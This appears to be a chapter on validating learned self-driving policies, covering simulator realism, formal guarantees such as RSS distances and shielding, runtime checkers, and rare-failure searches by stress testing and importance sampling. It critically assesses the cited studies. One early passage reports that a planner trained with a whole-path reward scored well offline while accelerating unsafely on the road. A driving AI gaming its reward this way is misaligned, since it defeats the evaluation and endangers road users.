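A policy can also fail on the road because the car has different cameras or meets different traffic from those in its training data. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) studied this problem with publicly released driving models. A person drove the team's vehicle for 51 minutes through 13.2 km of downtown streets, and the team used the recording both to adapt models and to test them.

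The team first scored 13 released planners in open loop, on frames from a part of the city set aside for testing. All scored below the human driver. They most often failed by planning to drive into the stationary car ahead when a queue began to move. Nine of the 13 did this in at least half of the frames where the car was waiting in a queue.

The researchers then adapted another planner, first by imitating the recorded drive and then by reinforcement learning with different rewards. They tested each version on 90 four-second events. The released planner had failed in open loop on half of these events.

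| Version | Open-loop score | Closed-loop success | At-fault collisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released planner | 0.698 | 82.2% | 4.4% |
| After imitation | 0.784 | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| Imitation, then reward for the whole planned path | 0.809 | 78.1% | 12.2% |
| Imitation, then reward for driving in generated video | 0.779 | 93.0% | 1.5% |
| Imitation, then human-anchored reward | 0.785 | 95.2% | 1.9% |

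Rewarding the whole planned path produced the best open-loop score but the worst success rate, because the car follows only the first half-second of each plan before making a new one. After this training, the first part of the plan was on average 0.70 m/s faster than the car's current speed. The reward hardly penalised this. Making the start of a human driver's path 1 m/s faster changed the score by less than 0.001. But the car carries out the fast first part every time it replans, so an uncorrected offset of 0.70 m/s would add about 5 m/s, or 18 km/h, over seven replans.

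The human-anchored method scores the path the car takes when it repeatedly follows the start of each plan. It updates the car's speed and position after each step, but keeps showing the planner the recorded camera images. It also gives a higher reward when changes in speed stay within the range of human drivers. Most of the benefit came from scoring the executed path, which achieved 94.4 per cent success without the human comparison. Keeping the recorded images gave similar results to generating new video, with about one-nineteenth of the computation for each practice drive. The difference between 95.2 and 93.0 per cent is only two events in 90.

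When the researchers repeated the experiment on NAVSIM data, rewarding the planned path no longer did harm. It raised closed-loop success slightly, from 88.3 per cent after imitation to 89.6, and the human-anchored reward raised it to 90.9. The choice of reward therefore made little difference on the NAVSIM events, whereas it had determined whether reinforcement learning helped on the downtown ones.

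Zhu and colleagues report no road driving by the adapted planner, although the paper's subtitle refers to real vehicles. All the closed-loop results for the five versions come from generated video, in which other road users repeat their recorded movements. The team ran its adapted object-detection software in the vehicle but measured its accuracy on recordings.

They also checked the generated video. A simulated car following the human driver's path completed all 90 events, so the simulation alone did not cause failures. The endpoints of plans made from generated and real images differed by a median of 15 cm, and the decision to go or stop matched in 99 per cent of frames. These checks are more reassuring about places where the human drove than about positions that only the planner reached.

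A further experiment measured how much object detection contributes to the gap by running a rule-based planner in 16-second simulated drives. With exact object positions, the planner succeeded in 89.7 per cent of drives and was at fault in a collision in 6.9 per cent. With positions from a released camera-based detector, success fell to 71.4 per cent and at-fault collisions rose to 25.8 per cent. Correcting the detector for the new cameras' height, angle and frame rate reduced at-fault collisions to 15.2 per cent. Benchmarks that supply exact positions leave out collisions caused by detection errors.

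### Measuring a simulator's realism

Developers can also test the simulator itself, by giving the same driving software a real situation and a simulated copy. The team behind *RealEngine* (2025), a simulator built from recorded scenes, did this with two driving models. It compared their PDM scores on real and simulated sensor data:

gap = |PDMS_real − PDMS_sim| / max(PDMS_real, PDMS_sim)

The gap was about 1 per cent. This measure compares scores rather than paths, so two different plans count as a perfect match if they score the same. The test was also open-loop, so small differences could not build up.

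Waabi, a Canadian company developing self-driving trucks, compares complete drives. Its chief executive, Raquel Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes how the company reconstructs a real drive in its simulator, including the other vehicles, weather and road conditions. The same release of the driving software then drives the simulated truck, with its own actions affecting what happens next. Waabi compares the two paths and calculates

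realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100.

Urtasun reports a score of 99.7 per cent. In TTNews' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, she explains that the simulator predicts a truck's surroundings to within 10 cm when the truck travels 30 metres. Waabi uses many thousands of clips, each about 20 seconds long.

This is a better test than comparing images because it includes errors in the sensors, the truck's movement and the computer's reaction time. It is also stricter than comparing overall statistics. Urtasun points out that a simulator could produce the right number of hard brakes even if the truck were braking for different reasons in simulation and on the road, such as imaginary pedestrians in one and scraps of tyre in the other.

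The 99.7 per cent score doesn't show the direction of the errors or how they are distributed across clips. At 30 m/s, a truck covers 600 metres in 20 seconds, and 0.3 per cent of that is 1.8 metres. An error of that size along the road would rarely matter, but a sideways error could put part of the truck in the next lane. An average can also hide rare failures. The score would still be 99.7 per cent if 997 clips out of 1,000 matched perfectly and the other three had a relative distance of 1.

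Urtasun's five published examples score between 99.0 and 99.8 per cent, and all involve ordinary motorway manoeuvres such as changing lanes or making room for merging traffic. A paired test requires a real drive for comparison, so it provides little evidence about the crashes and near-crashes for which companies most need simulation.

In the syndicated article TTNews carried, Jamie Shotton, chief scientist at Waabi's rival Wayve, called the match a strong result but said its significance was unclear without technical details. In Axios, the robotics professor Missy Cummings argued that companies do too little testing to know whether their simulated worlds are good enough. She also objected to using simulated data both to build these worlds and to validate them. Waabi's paired tests partly address her second objection because they compare simulation with real drives. But Waabi designed the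 score and ran the tests itself, and nobody outside the company appears to have repeated them.

### Comparisons with physical vehicles

Independent researchers have made similar comparisons, mostly with small vehicles. *Mind the Gap!* (2021) compared the failures of a small physical car with those of its simulated copy. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite it as evidence that failures found in simulation may only partly carry over to the physical vehicle.

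*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, 2025) compared four kinds of test using a small vehicle with a camera and lidar: pure simulation, a physical vehicle in a simulated environment, mixed reality and fully physical driving. The first two simplified important aspects of movement and sensing. Mixed reality, which adds virtual objects to real sensor data, made what the vehicle perceived more realistic without making the tests less safe or the vehicle harder to control. All the driving took place indoors, and results from a small vehicle may not apply to a full-sized one.

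Waabi's *Mixed reality testing pushes the boundaries of AV safety* describes a test in which a real, full-size truck drives on a track while software adds virtual hazards to its camera and lidar data. The truck's brakes, tyres and onboard computer are real, so the test avoids errors in simulating them, and a collision with a virtual car hurts nobody. The hazard is still simulated, so the truck may detect it more or less easily than a real one.

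*Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026), from the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi, provides the most direct comparison with full-sized cars. The company's researchers tested six versions of a driving policy in generated video and in real vehicles. For two kinds of error, dangerous lane changes and braking too late, the versions ranked in the same order in the simulator as on the road. The correlations were −0.88 and −0.84, presumably negative because versions with higher simulator scores made fewer errors on the road.

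This is encouraging, because developers often need to know which of several versions is safest. But with six versions, a correlation of 0.88 in size has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.24 to 0.99. Xiaomi presents the two errors as examples and does not give results for others, or the distance each version drove. A correlation also does not depend on scale, so it would be the same if the simulator showed every version making a tenth as many dangerous lane changes as it made on the road. A simulator could therefore help Xiaomi choose the best of the six versions and still greatly underestimate how often that version would endanger someone.

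## Mathematical guarantees and runtime checks

Even a thoroughly validated simulator can miss a new policy's faults, as *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) explains. Suppose engineers have shown that a simulator predicts the accident rate of their current policy almost perfectly. They then retrain the policy, and about once in a hundred million times it does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes an accident. If the simulated drivers carry on as normal, the simulator will miss the problem, however accurate it was for the old policy.

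A mathematical guarantee is a proof that some type of accident cannot happen, or has at most a stated probability, as long as certain assumptions hold. For learned driving policies, researchers have sought guarantees by restricting the policy to actions that are safe according to a model of traffic, by calculating the states from which the car can still avoid a crash, and by drawing statistical conclusions from sampled runs. These methods aim to do more than limit the average amount of unsafe behavior. Some also supply a *runtime check*, a separate component that inspects each proposed action while the car drives and can replace it.

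### A safe following distance

Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors, from the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed a set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They accepted that no car can rule out every collision, because a car surrounded by traffic cannot stop another vehicle from hitting it. RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes an accident and leaves room for reasonable mistakes by others. The rules apply however the car chooses its movements, so they can constrain a learned policy as well as a hand-written one.

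One rule sets the minimum distance to the car in front:

d = v_r·t + a·t²/2 + (v_r + a·t)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max), or zero if this is negative.

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars. The formula assumes that the front car brakes at b_max, the hardest braking anyone expects of it, and stops after v_f²/(2·b_max) metres. The rear car responds after a time t, and in the worst case it accelerates at a until then. After that it brakes at b_min or harder. The gap d lets the rear car stop just behind the front one.

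Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h), with t = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s². Then d = 15 + 0.25 + 120.1 − 56.3, or about 79 metres. The table changes one assumption at a time, except in the row for a slippery road.

| Assumption | Required distance |
|---|---|
| Original example | 79 m |
| Rear car brakes at 3 m/s² | 119 m |
| Rear car brakes at 6 m/s² | 39 m |
| Rear car brakes at 8 m/s² | 19 m |
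| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 60 m |
| Slippery road halves both braking figures | 143 m |
| Rear car takes 1 second to respond | 103 m |
| Front car stops instantly | 135 m |

The proof works for any of these values, but its guarantee holds on the road only if the values are realistic. If engineers assume that their car can brake at 8 m/s² but a wet road allows only 4, the car will follow at 19 metres when it needs at least 79. The assumption about how hard the car in front can brake also fails if that car hits a wall, because it then slows down much faster than it could by braking. Shalev-Shwartz and his co-authors left the values to discussions with regulators.

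The rule takes the positions and speeds of other vehicles as given. If the sensors miss a stopped lorry, the car cannot calculate its distance from it. The rule also does not determine whether the car should be in its lane, so a car could keep the required distance while following another into a lane closed for roadworks.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately. They propose that at least two independent subsystems should be able to detect any object, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving could then support a target of one death in a billion hours. The arithmetic is plausible if the subsystems are independent. If each makes a dangerous error in one hour out of 32,000, both will err in the same hour about once in a billion hours. By the 3/n bound, a little under 100,000 hours without an error would establish that rate for each subsystem. But if fog or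 glare affects both, their errors will coincide more often, and testing each one separately will not show how often.

### Shielding

*Shielding* limits a policy to actions that are safe according to a model of the surroundings, during and after training. The prediction module that Isele and colleagues used at junctions was a simple shield. In *Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees for Autonomous Driving*, Bouton, Karlsson and colleagues (2019) went further and calculated a probability for each action. Their simulated car had to turn left at a junction without traffic lights while avoiding one other car and one pedestrian. It could brake hard, brake moderately, hold its speed or accelerate.

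The researchers first divided positions into steps of 2 metres and speeds into steps of 1 or 2 m/s, and wrote down how likely each road user was to move from one state to the next. For every state s and action a, they then calculated the highest achievable probability of finishing the turn without a collision:

P(s, a) = Σ Pr(s′ | s, a) · max P(s′, a′)

The sum covers every possible next state s′, and the maximum covers the actions a′ available there. The calculation starts with a value of 1 for states in which the car has completed the turn and 0 for all others, and repeats until the values converge. This procedure is a form of model checking, which can also provide evidence for a safety case. The policy could choose only actions whose probability of completing the turn was above 0.9999, and reinforcement learning trained it to finish quickly within that limit. If no action qualified, the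 car took the safest one.

| Policy, with one car and one pedestrian | Collisions in 10,000 runs | Average time steps |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written rules | 3.62% | 42.1 |
| Reinforcement learning with a collision penalty | 0.96% | 22.2 |
| Random choice among permitted actions | 0% | 87.3 |
| Reinforcement learning among permitted actions | 0% | 28.5 |

With the shield on, even random choices caused no collisions, so the safety came from the shield, while learning made the car faster. The shielded policy still took 28 per cent longer than the unshielded one. Penalties alone did not match the shielded policy's safety in the researchers' tests. A small penalty left some collisions, and the largest they tried made the car stay where it was.

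Ten thousand runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 3 in 10,000, three times the permitted risk. Bouton and colleagues warn that more simulations might produce collisions. The guarantee may also be weaker than it looks, because the probability for each action assumes that the car takes the safest action at every later step, whereas the trained policy keeps choosing the fastest permitted action. A policy that took almost the full permitted risk at each of 28 steps could collide in about 0.28 per cent of its turns. Even a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would be poor on the road, since a car making 20 such turns a day would collide about once every 500 days.

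The guarantee also depends on the traffic model. The simulated driver always gave way to a crossing pedestrian, and the car knew from the start which way that driver would turn. Adding road users quickly makes the calculation harder because their possible states multiply. The grid had 204 states for the car, 793 for the other vehicle and 145 for the pedestrian, or about 23 million combinations. To keep the calculation manageable, the researchers solved the problem separately for the other vehicle and the pedestrian, and permitted only actions acceptable in both solutions. This is an approximation, because an action that is safe when each is considered alone can still lead to a position where avoiding one means hitting the other. When no action was acceptable in both solutions, the car braked hard, which the researchers describe as always safe in this scenario.

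### Reachability

A collision can become unavoidable while the car is still well clear of the obstacle. At 30 m/s, a car that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 56 metres to stop. If something blocks the whole road 50 metres ahead, the car will hit it whatever the policy does. *Hamilton–Jacobi reachability* is a mathematical method for finding all such states. It starts with a function h(x), which is negative when state x is safe and positive when the car has collided or lost control. It then calculates

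V(x) = the lowest value that control can ensure, against the worst disturbance, for the maximum of h over the time ahead.

If V(x) is zero or less, the car can stay safe over that period despite any disturbance within the assumed limits. V depends on the worst moment under the worst such disturbance, whereas a CMDP's cost adds up violations and averages them over trips.

The exact calculation normally uses a grid, and a grid with 100 values for each of six quantities has a trillion cells. Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Emergency Collision Avoidance*, estimated V with a neural network instead. Five professional drivers carried out more than 300 avoidance manoeuvres around a stationary obstacle, which gave about 4.4 million training samples after the team added mirrored and shifted copies. The researchers then used the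 estimate as the cost in a CMDP and trained a policy to steer around the obstacle. Estimating V from data loses the proof, and so does limiting only the average cost.

In simulation on a slippery surface, the full method and two simpler versions avoided the obstacle with all ten random seeds. Afterwards, the full method always returned to its lane and reached the target, while a version whose cost reflected only current danger did so 70 per cent of the time. If each seed gave one run, the difference between ten successes and seven could easily be chance.

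The team also tested the policy in a production car at about 15 m/s, with electronic stability control switched off. Stopping from that speed on such a slippery surface takes about 38 metres even with perfect braking, so a driver may have to steer around an obstacle. Both the learned policy and a conventional planner avoided the obstacle. The learned policy turned the wheels by at most 5 degrees, compared with 11 for the planner, and the car's peak rate of rotation was about half as high. Jiang and colleagues report only one comparison, with one stationary obstacle, and leave moving obstacles and other traffic to future work. The test shows that such a policy can control a real car near the limit of its grip, but one run is not enough to establish how reliably it can do so.

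Guan and Li (2026), in *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, apply a similar idea to a policy that already drives well. They look for "feasible" states, from which the original policy will stay safe indefinitely, and "recoverable" states, from which it would eventually crash but a correction can first bring the car back to a feasible state. A gate leaves the original policy alone in feasible states and adds a learned correction in recoverable ones.

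Their theorem guarantees safety if disturbances always leave the car in a feasible or recoverable state and each action has exactly one possible outcome. The first condition is close to assuming the conclusion, because a recoverable state is defined as one from which the car can be saved. The practical difficulty is recognising these states, which the system does with neural networks and hand-set thresholds.

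The researchers tested the method on 1,708 nuPlan scenarios. The original policy collided or left the road in 244 of them.

| Policy | Unsafe scenarios repaired | Safe scenarios made unsafe | Total unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | – | 244 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 111 | 593 | 726 |
| Gated corrections | 117 | 13 | 140 |

Both methods repaired nearly the same number of scenarios, but ordinary reinforcement learning, which changed the whole network and trained only on failures, tripled the total number of unsafe scenarios. This result is strong evidence for limiting where a correction can act. The 13 new failures also show that the working system did not fully achieve what the theorem guarantees. With perfect knowledge of the two sets, the gate would never have opened where the original policy was safe, but it opened in about 85 of those scenarios.

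### Certificates from sampled runs

Shielding and exact reachability require a model of how the car and traffic behave. A statistical certificate needs only samples of what happened next. Wu, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems*, build theirs from a *barrier function*. This is a score h that is zero or more inside a safe range and negative outside it. If every possible step satisfies

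h(next state) ≥ γ · h(current state), with γ between 0 and 1,

then the score can never become negative, and the system can never leave the safe range. Nobody can check every step of an unknown system, so Wu and his co-authors look for a function that satisfies the condition on all of their samples. With N samples, they can then state with confidence 1 − δ that at least a share 1 − α₁ of the states in the range have a probability of at least 1 − α₂ of still being in it one step later. The required number is

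N ≥ (2 / (α₁α₂)) · (ln(1/δ) + m + 1),

where m is the number of adjustable coefficients in the barrier function. With α₁ and α₂ at 5 per cent, δ at one in a million and four coefficients, this is 15,053 samples.

The certificate guarantees at least a 95 per cent chance of remaining safe for one step, but the guarantee may not cover up to 5 per cent of states. The 99.9999 per cent figure is the confidence that this guarantee holds, not the probability of safety. If every step only just met the 95 per cent limit, the chance of staying in range would fall below one half after 14 steps. Lowering both α₁ and α₂ to one in 10,000 would require nearly 4 billion samples. Wu and colleagues say that their method cannot guarantee that every trajectory is safe, and they intend it for repeated use as the system runs.

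The researchers tested three versions in CARLA. All three certified that the simulator's built-in speed controller, which is not a learned policy, would keep a car between 20 and 60 km/h. The second test used a policy trained by reinforcement learning to follow another car at a distance of 5 to 15 metres. In this test, the two versions that require every sample to satisfy the barrier condition gave no valid guarantee, even when the researchers relaxed α₂ to 50 per cent. The third version requires the condition to hold only on average and gives each state its own probability. Its lower limit on the chance of staying in range for one more step averaged about 84 per cent and could not exceed 94 per cent for any state.

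A failed certificate does not prove that the policy is dangerous, because a better barrier function might exist. A successful certificate would depend on the designer's choice of safe range. With both cars at 60 km/h and the RSS assumptions from the earlier example, the minimum following distance is 30 metres. The follower could therefore be too close on every step while staying within its certified range.

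### Adding a check to an existing policy

A runtime check can also work without a full traffic model if it estimates the danger of each action as the car drives. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (Tomashevskiy, 2026), the check turns the cost budget for a whole trip into a limit for each action:

limit = g · (B − C) / (T − t)

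The check limits the cost of each action to g(B − C)/(T − t), where B is the budget, C is the cost so far, and T − t is the number of steps left. The factor g is at most 1 and falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. If the proposed action exceeds the limit, the check substitutes a fallback. With a budget of 2 over 100 steps and g at 1, the first limit is 0.02. If the car's total cost is only 0.5 after 50 steps, the limit rises to 0.03. If every action respects the limit, each trip stays within the budget, which is a stronger guarantee than keeping the average over many trips within it.

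The budget part of the formula cannot fall while every action respects the limit, so the check can become stricter only through g or after a fallback exceeds the limit. Tomashevskiy instead describes the check as becoming stricter as the budget runs down. The proof assumes that an acceptable fallback always exists and that the cost estimate is accurate.

Across four simulated driving tasks and four traffic settings, the check reduced the average collision rate from 8.22 to 0.69 per cent. The policy was the same with and without the check, so the reduction came from the check. The remaining collisions are compatible with the proof, which covers an estimate of how close other vehicles are, not collisions themselves. It is harder to explain why the minimum distance to other vehicles or the road edge was smaller with the check in 15 of the 16 combinations of task and traffic, although the check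 is meant to block actions that bring the car too close. Tomashevskiy interprets this as selective intervention. It could also mean that the distance and risk measures are inconsistent, so the results need repeating before anyone relies on their size.

*Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a more elaborate layer on all 220 Bench2Drive routes. The layer leaves the VAD planner unchanged. An optimiser starts from the planner's path and from alternatives such as braking or moving sideways, and produces several candidate paths for the next three seconds. The layer rejects any candidate that comes within 5 cm of another road user's predicted position, and follows the best of the rest. Separately, a forward radar limits the car's speed so that the car can stop before reaching the nearest object it is approaching.

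Collisions fell from 117 to 97, and the share of routes completed without an infraction rose from 20.9 to 28.6 per cent. Chance alone could produce a difference of 20 between counts of this size. But the cars also got further along their routes, so collisions per kilometre fell by 31 per cent, from 8.19 to 5.62, which is harder to explain by chance. The layer clearly improved a weak planner, but even with it the cars collided more than five times per kilometre on these difficult routes. The result is also limited to simulation. The planner and the layer together need about 230 milliseconds per step, and CARLA waits for them to finish, while real traffic would keep moving.

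### Assuring a checker instead of a policy

The main argument for runtime checks is that a checker can be much simpler than the policy it supervises. The RSS distance depends on six numbers, and an engineer can test how each one affects it. Nobody can inspect the millions or billions of parameters in a driving network that way. If a guarantee holds for any action the policy might propose, it also still holds after the policy is retrained, whereas a count of miles driven would strictly have to restart. After a crash, investigators can recalculate the checker's formula to find out whether the car broke its own rule.

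This argument is convincing for narrow physical questions such as following distance, but weaker for driving as a whole. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) still lists runtime safety assurance as an open problem.

Checkers often rely on the same perception as the policy, as Waymo's validation layer may, so they can miss the same hazards. Hu and colleagues' layer tests candidate paths against the planner's own predictions of other road users. If the planner has not detected a pedestrian, a path through that pedestrian passes the test. Hu and colleagues therefore state that a pass is not a formal safety certificate. Their radar limit is more independent because it does not use the planner's output, but it covers only objects ahead that the car is approaching. Assuring even a simple checker also requires assuring its inputs, which can be complicated.

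The checker also needs a safe fallback when it rejects an action. Braking hard was always safe at the simulated junction that Bouton and colleagues used, but on a motorway it can cause a rear-end collision. In one recorded scene that Guan and Li replayed, the original policy slowed for a red light and collided with a vehicle entering from the side. The corrected policy avoided the collision by speeding up. Their definition of safety covers collisions and leaving the road but not red lights, so a correction that ran the light would also have counted as a success. When the layer from Hu and colleagues finds no acceptable path, the car follows the middle of its route at its current speed, subject to the radar limit. This fallback has not been shown to avoid the road users who made every other path unacceptable.

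A checker strict enough to catch most dangers may also make the car too cautious. At 30 m/s, the 79-metre RSS gap is large enough for other drivers to move into, and each time one does, the car has to drop back. A checker that inspects ten actions a second and wrongly rejects only one in a million would still make the car brake needlessly about once every 28 hours of driving.

Hu and colleagues measured part of this trade-off. When they required candidate paths to avoid every reasonably likely movement of other road users instead of only the most likely one, the share of moments with no acceptable path rose from 11.2 to 22.6 per cent. In a separate test on 36 routes, they removed the optimiser's reward for making progress. Collisions fell from 10 to 2, but the car completed only 15 routes instead of 22, and it may have avoided some collisions only because it never reached the places where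 they would have happened.

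## Simulated searches for rare failures

A runtime check covers only the dangers its designers modelled, so developers also look for dangers the designers missed. Finding these in ordinary traffic could take the hundreds of millions of miles calculated earlier, and most of that driving would be uneventful even in a simulator. Researchers therefore alter the simulated traffic or sensor data to provoke failures, often by using reinforcement learning to control the other cars, whether or not the car being tested was trained that way.

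Some searches are meant to find failures so that engineers can fix them. Others estimate how often failures would happen in normal traffic. A search that crashes a car in nine runs out of ten is good at finding failures, but the car's crash rate in normal traffic could still be one in a million.

### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely way in which a system can fail. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) demonstrated it on a collision-avoidance system for aircraft, and Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, adapted it to cars. In their simulation, a car approached a pedestrian crossing while the tester controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's measurements of them. The tester tries to

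maximise P(a₀, …, aₜ)  subject to the run ending in a collision,

where a₀ to aₜ are its choices at each step and P is their probability under a model of normal pedestrians and sensors.

The researchers turned this into a reward. A run that ended without a collision lost 10,000 points and a further 1,000 for each metre between the car and the nearest pedestrian, so near misses scored higher than wide ones. The reward also fell by log(1 + M) at each step, where M measures how unusual the tester's choices were. Training therefore favoured collisions that involved less unusual behaviour.

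The tester found collisions by exploiting a known weakness. The car ignored anyone who had not yet stepped into the road, so it could not react in time to people moving quickly from the kerb. The pedestrian model was also crude. Its pedestrians on average held their course whatever the car did, so the "most likely" collision was the most likely only for pedestrians who behave that way.

Corso, Du and colleagues (2019) reported in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* that adaptive stress testing tends to find crashes no car could avoid, and to find the same type repeatedly. When they added knowledge about driving to the tester's reward, they found a wider range of failures.

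Both problems reappeared when Warner, Eddy and colleagues worked with Torc Robotics to test a commercial truck planner (*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). In the simulation, a car cut in front of the truck while the tester distorted the truck's estimate of the car's position. The researchers also tried diffusion-based failure sampling, which repeatedly retrains a generative model on the errors that brought the two vehicles closest together. Each search had 1,000 training runs before the evaluation in the table.

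| Source of position errors | Runs | Ended in collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,000 | 0% | – |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion-based sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The 2,000 runs without a crash are compatible, by the 3/n bound, with a true crash rate of up to 0.15 per cent for this manoeuvre. Neither search narrows that range. Adaptive stress testing produced collisions with little computation, but they followed similar patterns and depended on errors that were much less likely than those in the diffusion method's collisions. Warner and colleagues judged four of the nine diffusion collisions unavoidable, because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 m/s². The other five were planner failures that engineers can investigate.

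Warner and colleagues took the size of the errors from a specification rather than from measurements of a sensor. They argue that a truck whose sensors meet the specification should be at least as safe as their results indicate. But their model draws a new error at each step, whereas a real sensor might misplace a car in the same direction for several seconds.

### Importance sampling

To estimate a crash rate, a tester has to know how likely each simulated crash would be in normal traffic. In plain simulation this is simple, because the simulated traffic is meant to be normal. If a run ends in a crash with probability p, the estimate from n runs has a relative standard error of

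√((1 − p) / (n·p)).

Estimating a failure probability of one in a million with a 10 per cent error takes about 100 million runs. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026), a paper on the statistics of rare failures, gives a rule that agrees with this: a probability of 10⁻ʳ needs 10ʳ⁺² runs.

*Importance sampling* makes dangerous events common in the simulator and then corrects for having done so:

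1. Build a model of normal traffic that gives each possible run x a probability P(x).
2. Choose different probabilities q(x), under which dangerous runs are more common.
3. Simulate n runs drawn from q.
4. Give each run that crashes a weight of P(x)/q(x), and every other run a score of zero.
5. Add up the scores and divide by n.

This gives the right answer on average because q(x) cancels out:

Σ q(x) · [P(x)/q(x)] · crash(x) = Σ P(x) · crash(x) = p,

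where crash(x) is 1 if the run crashes and 0 if it does not. Suppose drivers cut in sharply on one trip in 1,000, and the simulator makes them do so on every second trip. A crash that follows a sharp cut-in then counts as 0.001/0.5, or 0.002 of a crash.

In an ideal case, the new probabilities make one run in ten crash, and every crash has the same weight. If the true probability of a crash is one in a million, that weight is 10⁻⁶/0.1 = 10⁻⁵. The relative error after n runs is √(0.9/(0.1·n)) = √(9/n), which falls to 10 per cent at n = 900. Reaching the same error with the original probabilities would take about 100 million runs. The 900 runs produce about 90 crashes, so the estimated probability is about 90 × 10⁻⁵ / 900, or one in a million.

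In practice the weights are unequal, which makes the method less efficient and sometimes misleading. Suppose half the true risk comes from a type of crash that makes up only 1 per cent of the simulated crashes. Each of these crashes must have 99 times the weight of an ordinary one, and reducing the error to 10 per cent now takes about 25,000 runs. A tester who stopped at 900 runs would have a 41 per cent chance of seeing no crashes of this type. The estimate would then be about half the true rate, and the tester could not detect the problem from the results, because all the crashes in the sample would have equal weights.

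*Subset simulation*, another way to reach rare events, splits a rare event into stages that are each fairly likely, such as coming within ever smaller distances of a collision. If each of six stages has a one-in-ten chance of being reached from the one before, the event has a one-in-a-million chance. *From Research to Practice* (2026) reports that industry practitioners say they already use similar techniques, but that the large number of variables in a traffic scenario limits these techniques.

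### Dense reinforcement learning

Traffic has so many variables that good values of q are difficult to choose by hand. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network to choose them. Ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this because crashes are too rare. In nearly every step of a simulated drive, nothing the other cars could do would affect the chance of a crash, so those steps add only noise to the training.

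Dense reinforcement learning estimates at each step whether a crash is possible within about the next second, deletes the steps where it isn't, and joins the remaining critical steps together. It then uses the result of the run to train only on those critical steps. Feng and colleagues proved that if the deleted steps make no difference, the average training update stays the same and its random variation shrinks. To test this, they trained the eight cars nearest the test car to make it crash. Their method discarded 99.3 per cent of the steps and learned to cause more crashes, while ordinary reinforcement learning on the full data made no progress.

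When used to estimate crash rates, the network influenced the background cars only at critical moments, when it set the probability that the most threatening car would make a dangerous manoeuvre. Otherwise, the cars drove as recorded Michigan drivers did. The reward was highest when the final estimate varied least. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30 per cent.

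| Setting | Plain simulation | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car, highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The real car was a Lincoln MKZ running Autoware, an open-source automated driving system. It drove among virtual cars on two test tracks in Michigan, the American Center for Mobility and Mcity.

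Feng and colleagues report a speed-up of 1,000 to 100,000 times, but the upper end comes from track tests that used a simpler traffic model. They calculated that their full model would still require around 10,000 laps of the track, too many for a university group. The simulated tests, with speed-ups of about 1,000 to 2,400 times, are a better guide to what the method achieves in realistic traffic.

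On the 400-metre highway, they also ran more than 200 million plain simulations, and the two methods agreed on the crash rate within the test's precision. The car crashed in 0.32 per cent of runs with the trained traffic, compared with 0.000016 per cent in normal traffic. At the higher crash rate, about 9,300 runs would have been enough if the weights had been equal. The method needed ten times as many, so its weights were far from equal.

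### Autoware's crash rate in 2026

Some of the same researchers later proposed an independent safety test based on the method. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, ran a newer version of Autoware through about 3,500 laps of a simulated Mcity. They estimated that it crashes 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, or once every 330 miles, compared with about once every 330,000 miles for human drivers in Michigan.

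The laps also exposed a fault nobody had been looking for. When another vehicle edged into a small roundabout at a particular relative position, Autoware replanned its path and then stayed stuck. Someone writing test scenarios by hand would find it hard to think of such a precise combination of positions. The developers fixed the fault after the researchers reported it.

A crash rate this high is a weak test of importance sampling, because plain simulation could have measured it to within 30 per cent in about 10,000 miles. The method matters most for systems about as safe as people, and the 2023 highway simulation still provides the stronger evidence for that case. Liu and colleagues also gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so the result excludes crashes that begin with a detection error.

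Autoware had right of way in several of its crashes, for example when an aggressive driver forced their way into a roundabout. Liu and colleagues count this as a weakness because a careful driver would have slowed down. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), Li, Sifakis and colleagues argue that a test should not fail a car for a crash that somebody else caused by breaking the rules. They cite an analysis of the search tool AV-Fuzzer that found other vehicles were to blame for 151 of 192 crashes.

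The objection is strong against a search that only collects failures, because engineers could waste months on crashes no car could have prevented. It is weaker against a crash rate, because real drivers do run red lights and, if the weights are right, these crashes count only as often as they would happen on the road. The comparison with human drivers also includes crashes that were the other driver's fault.

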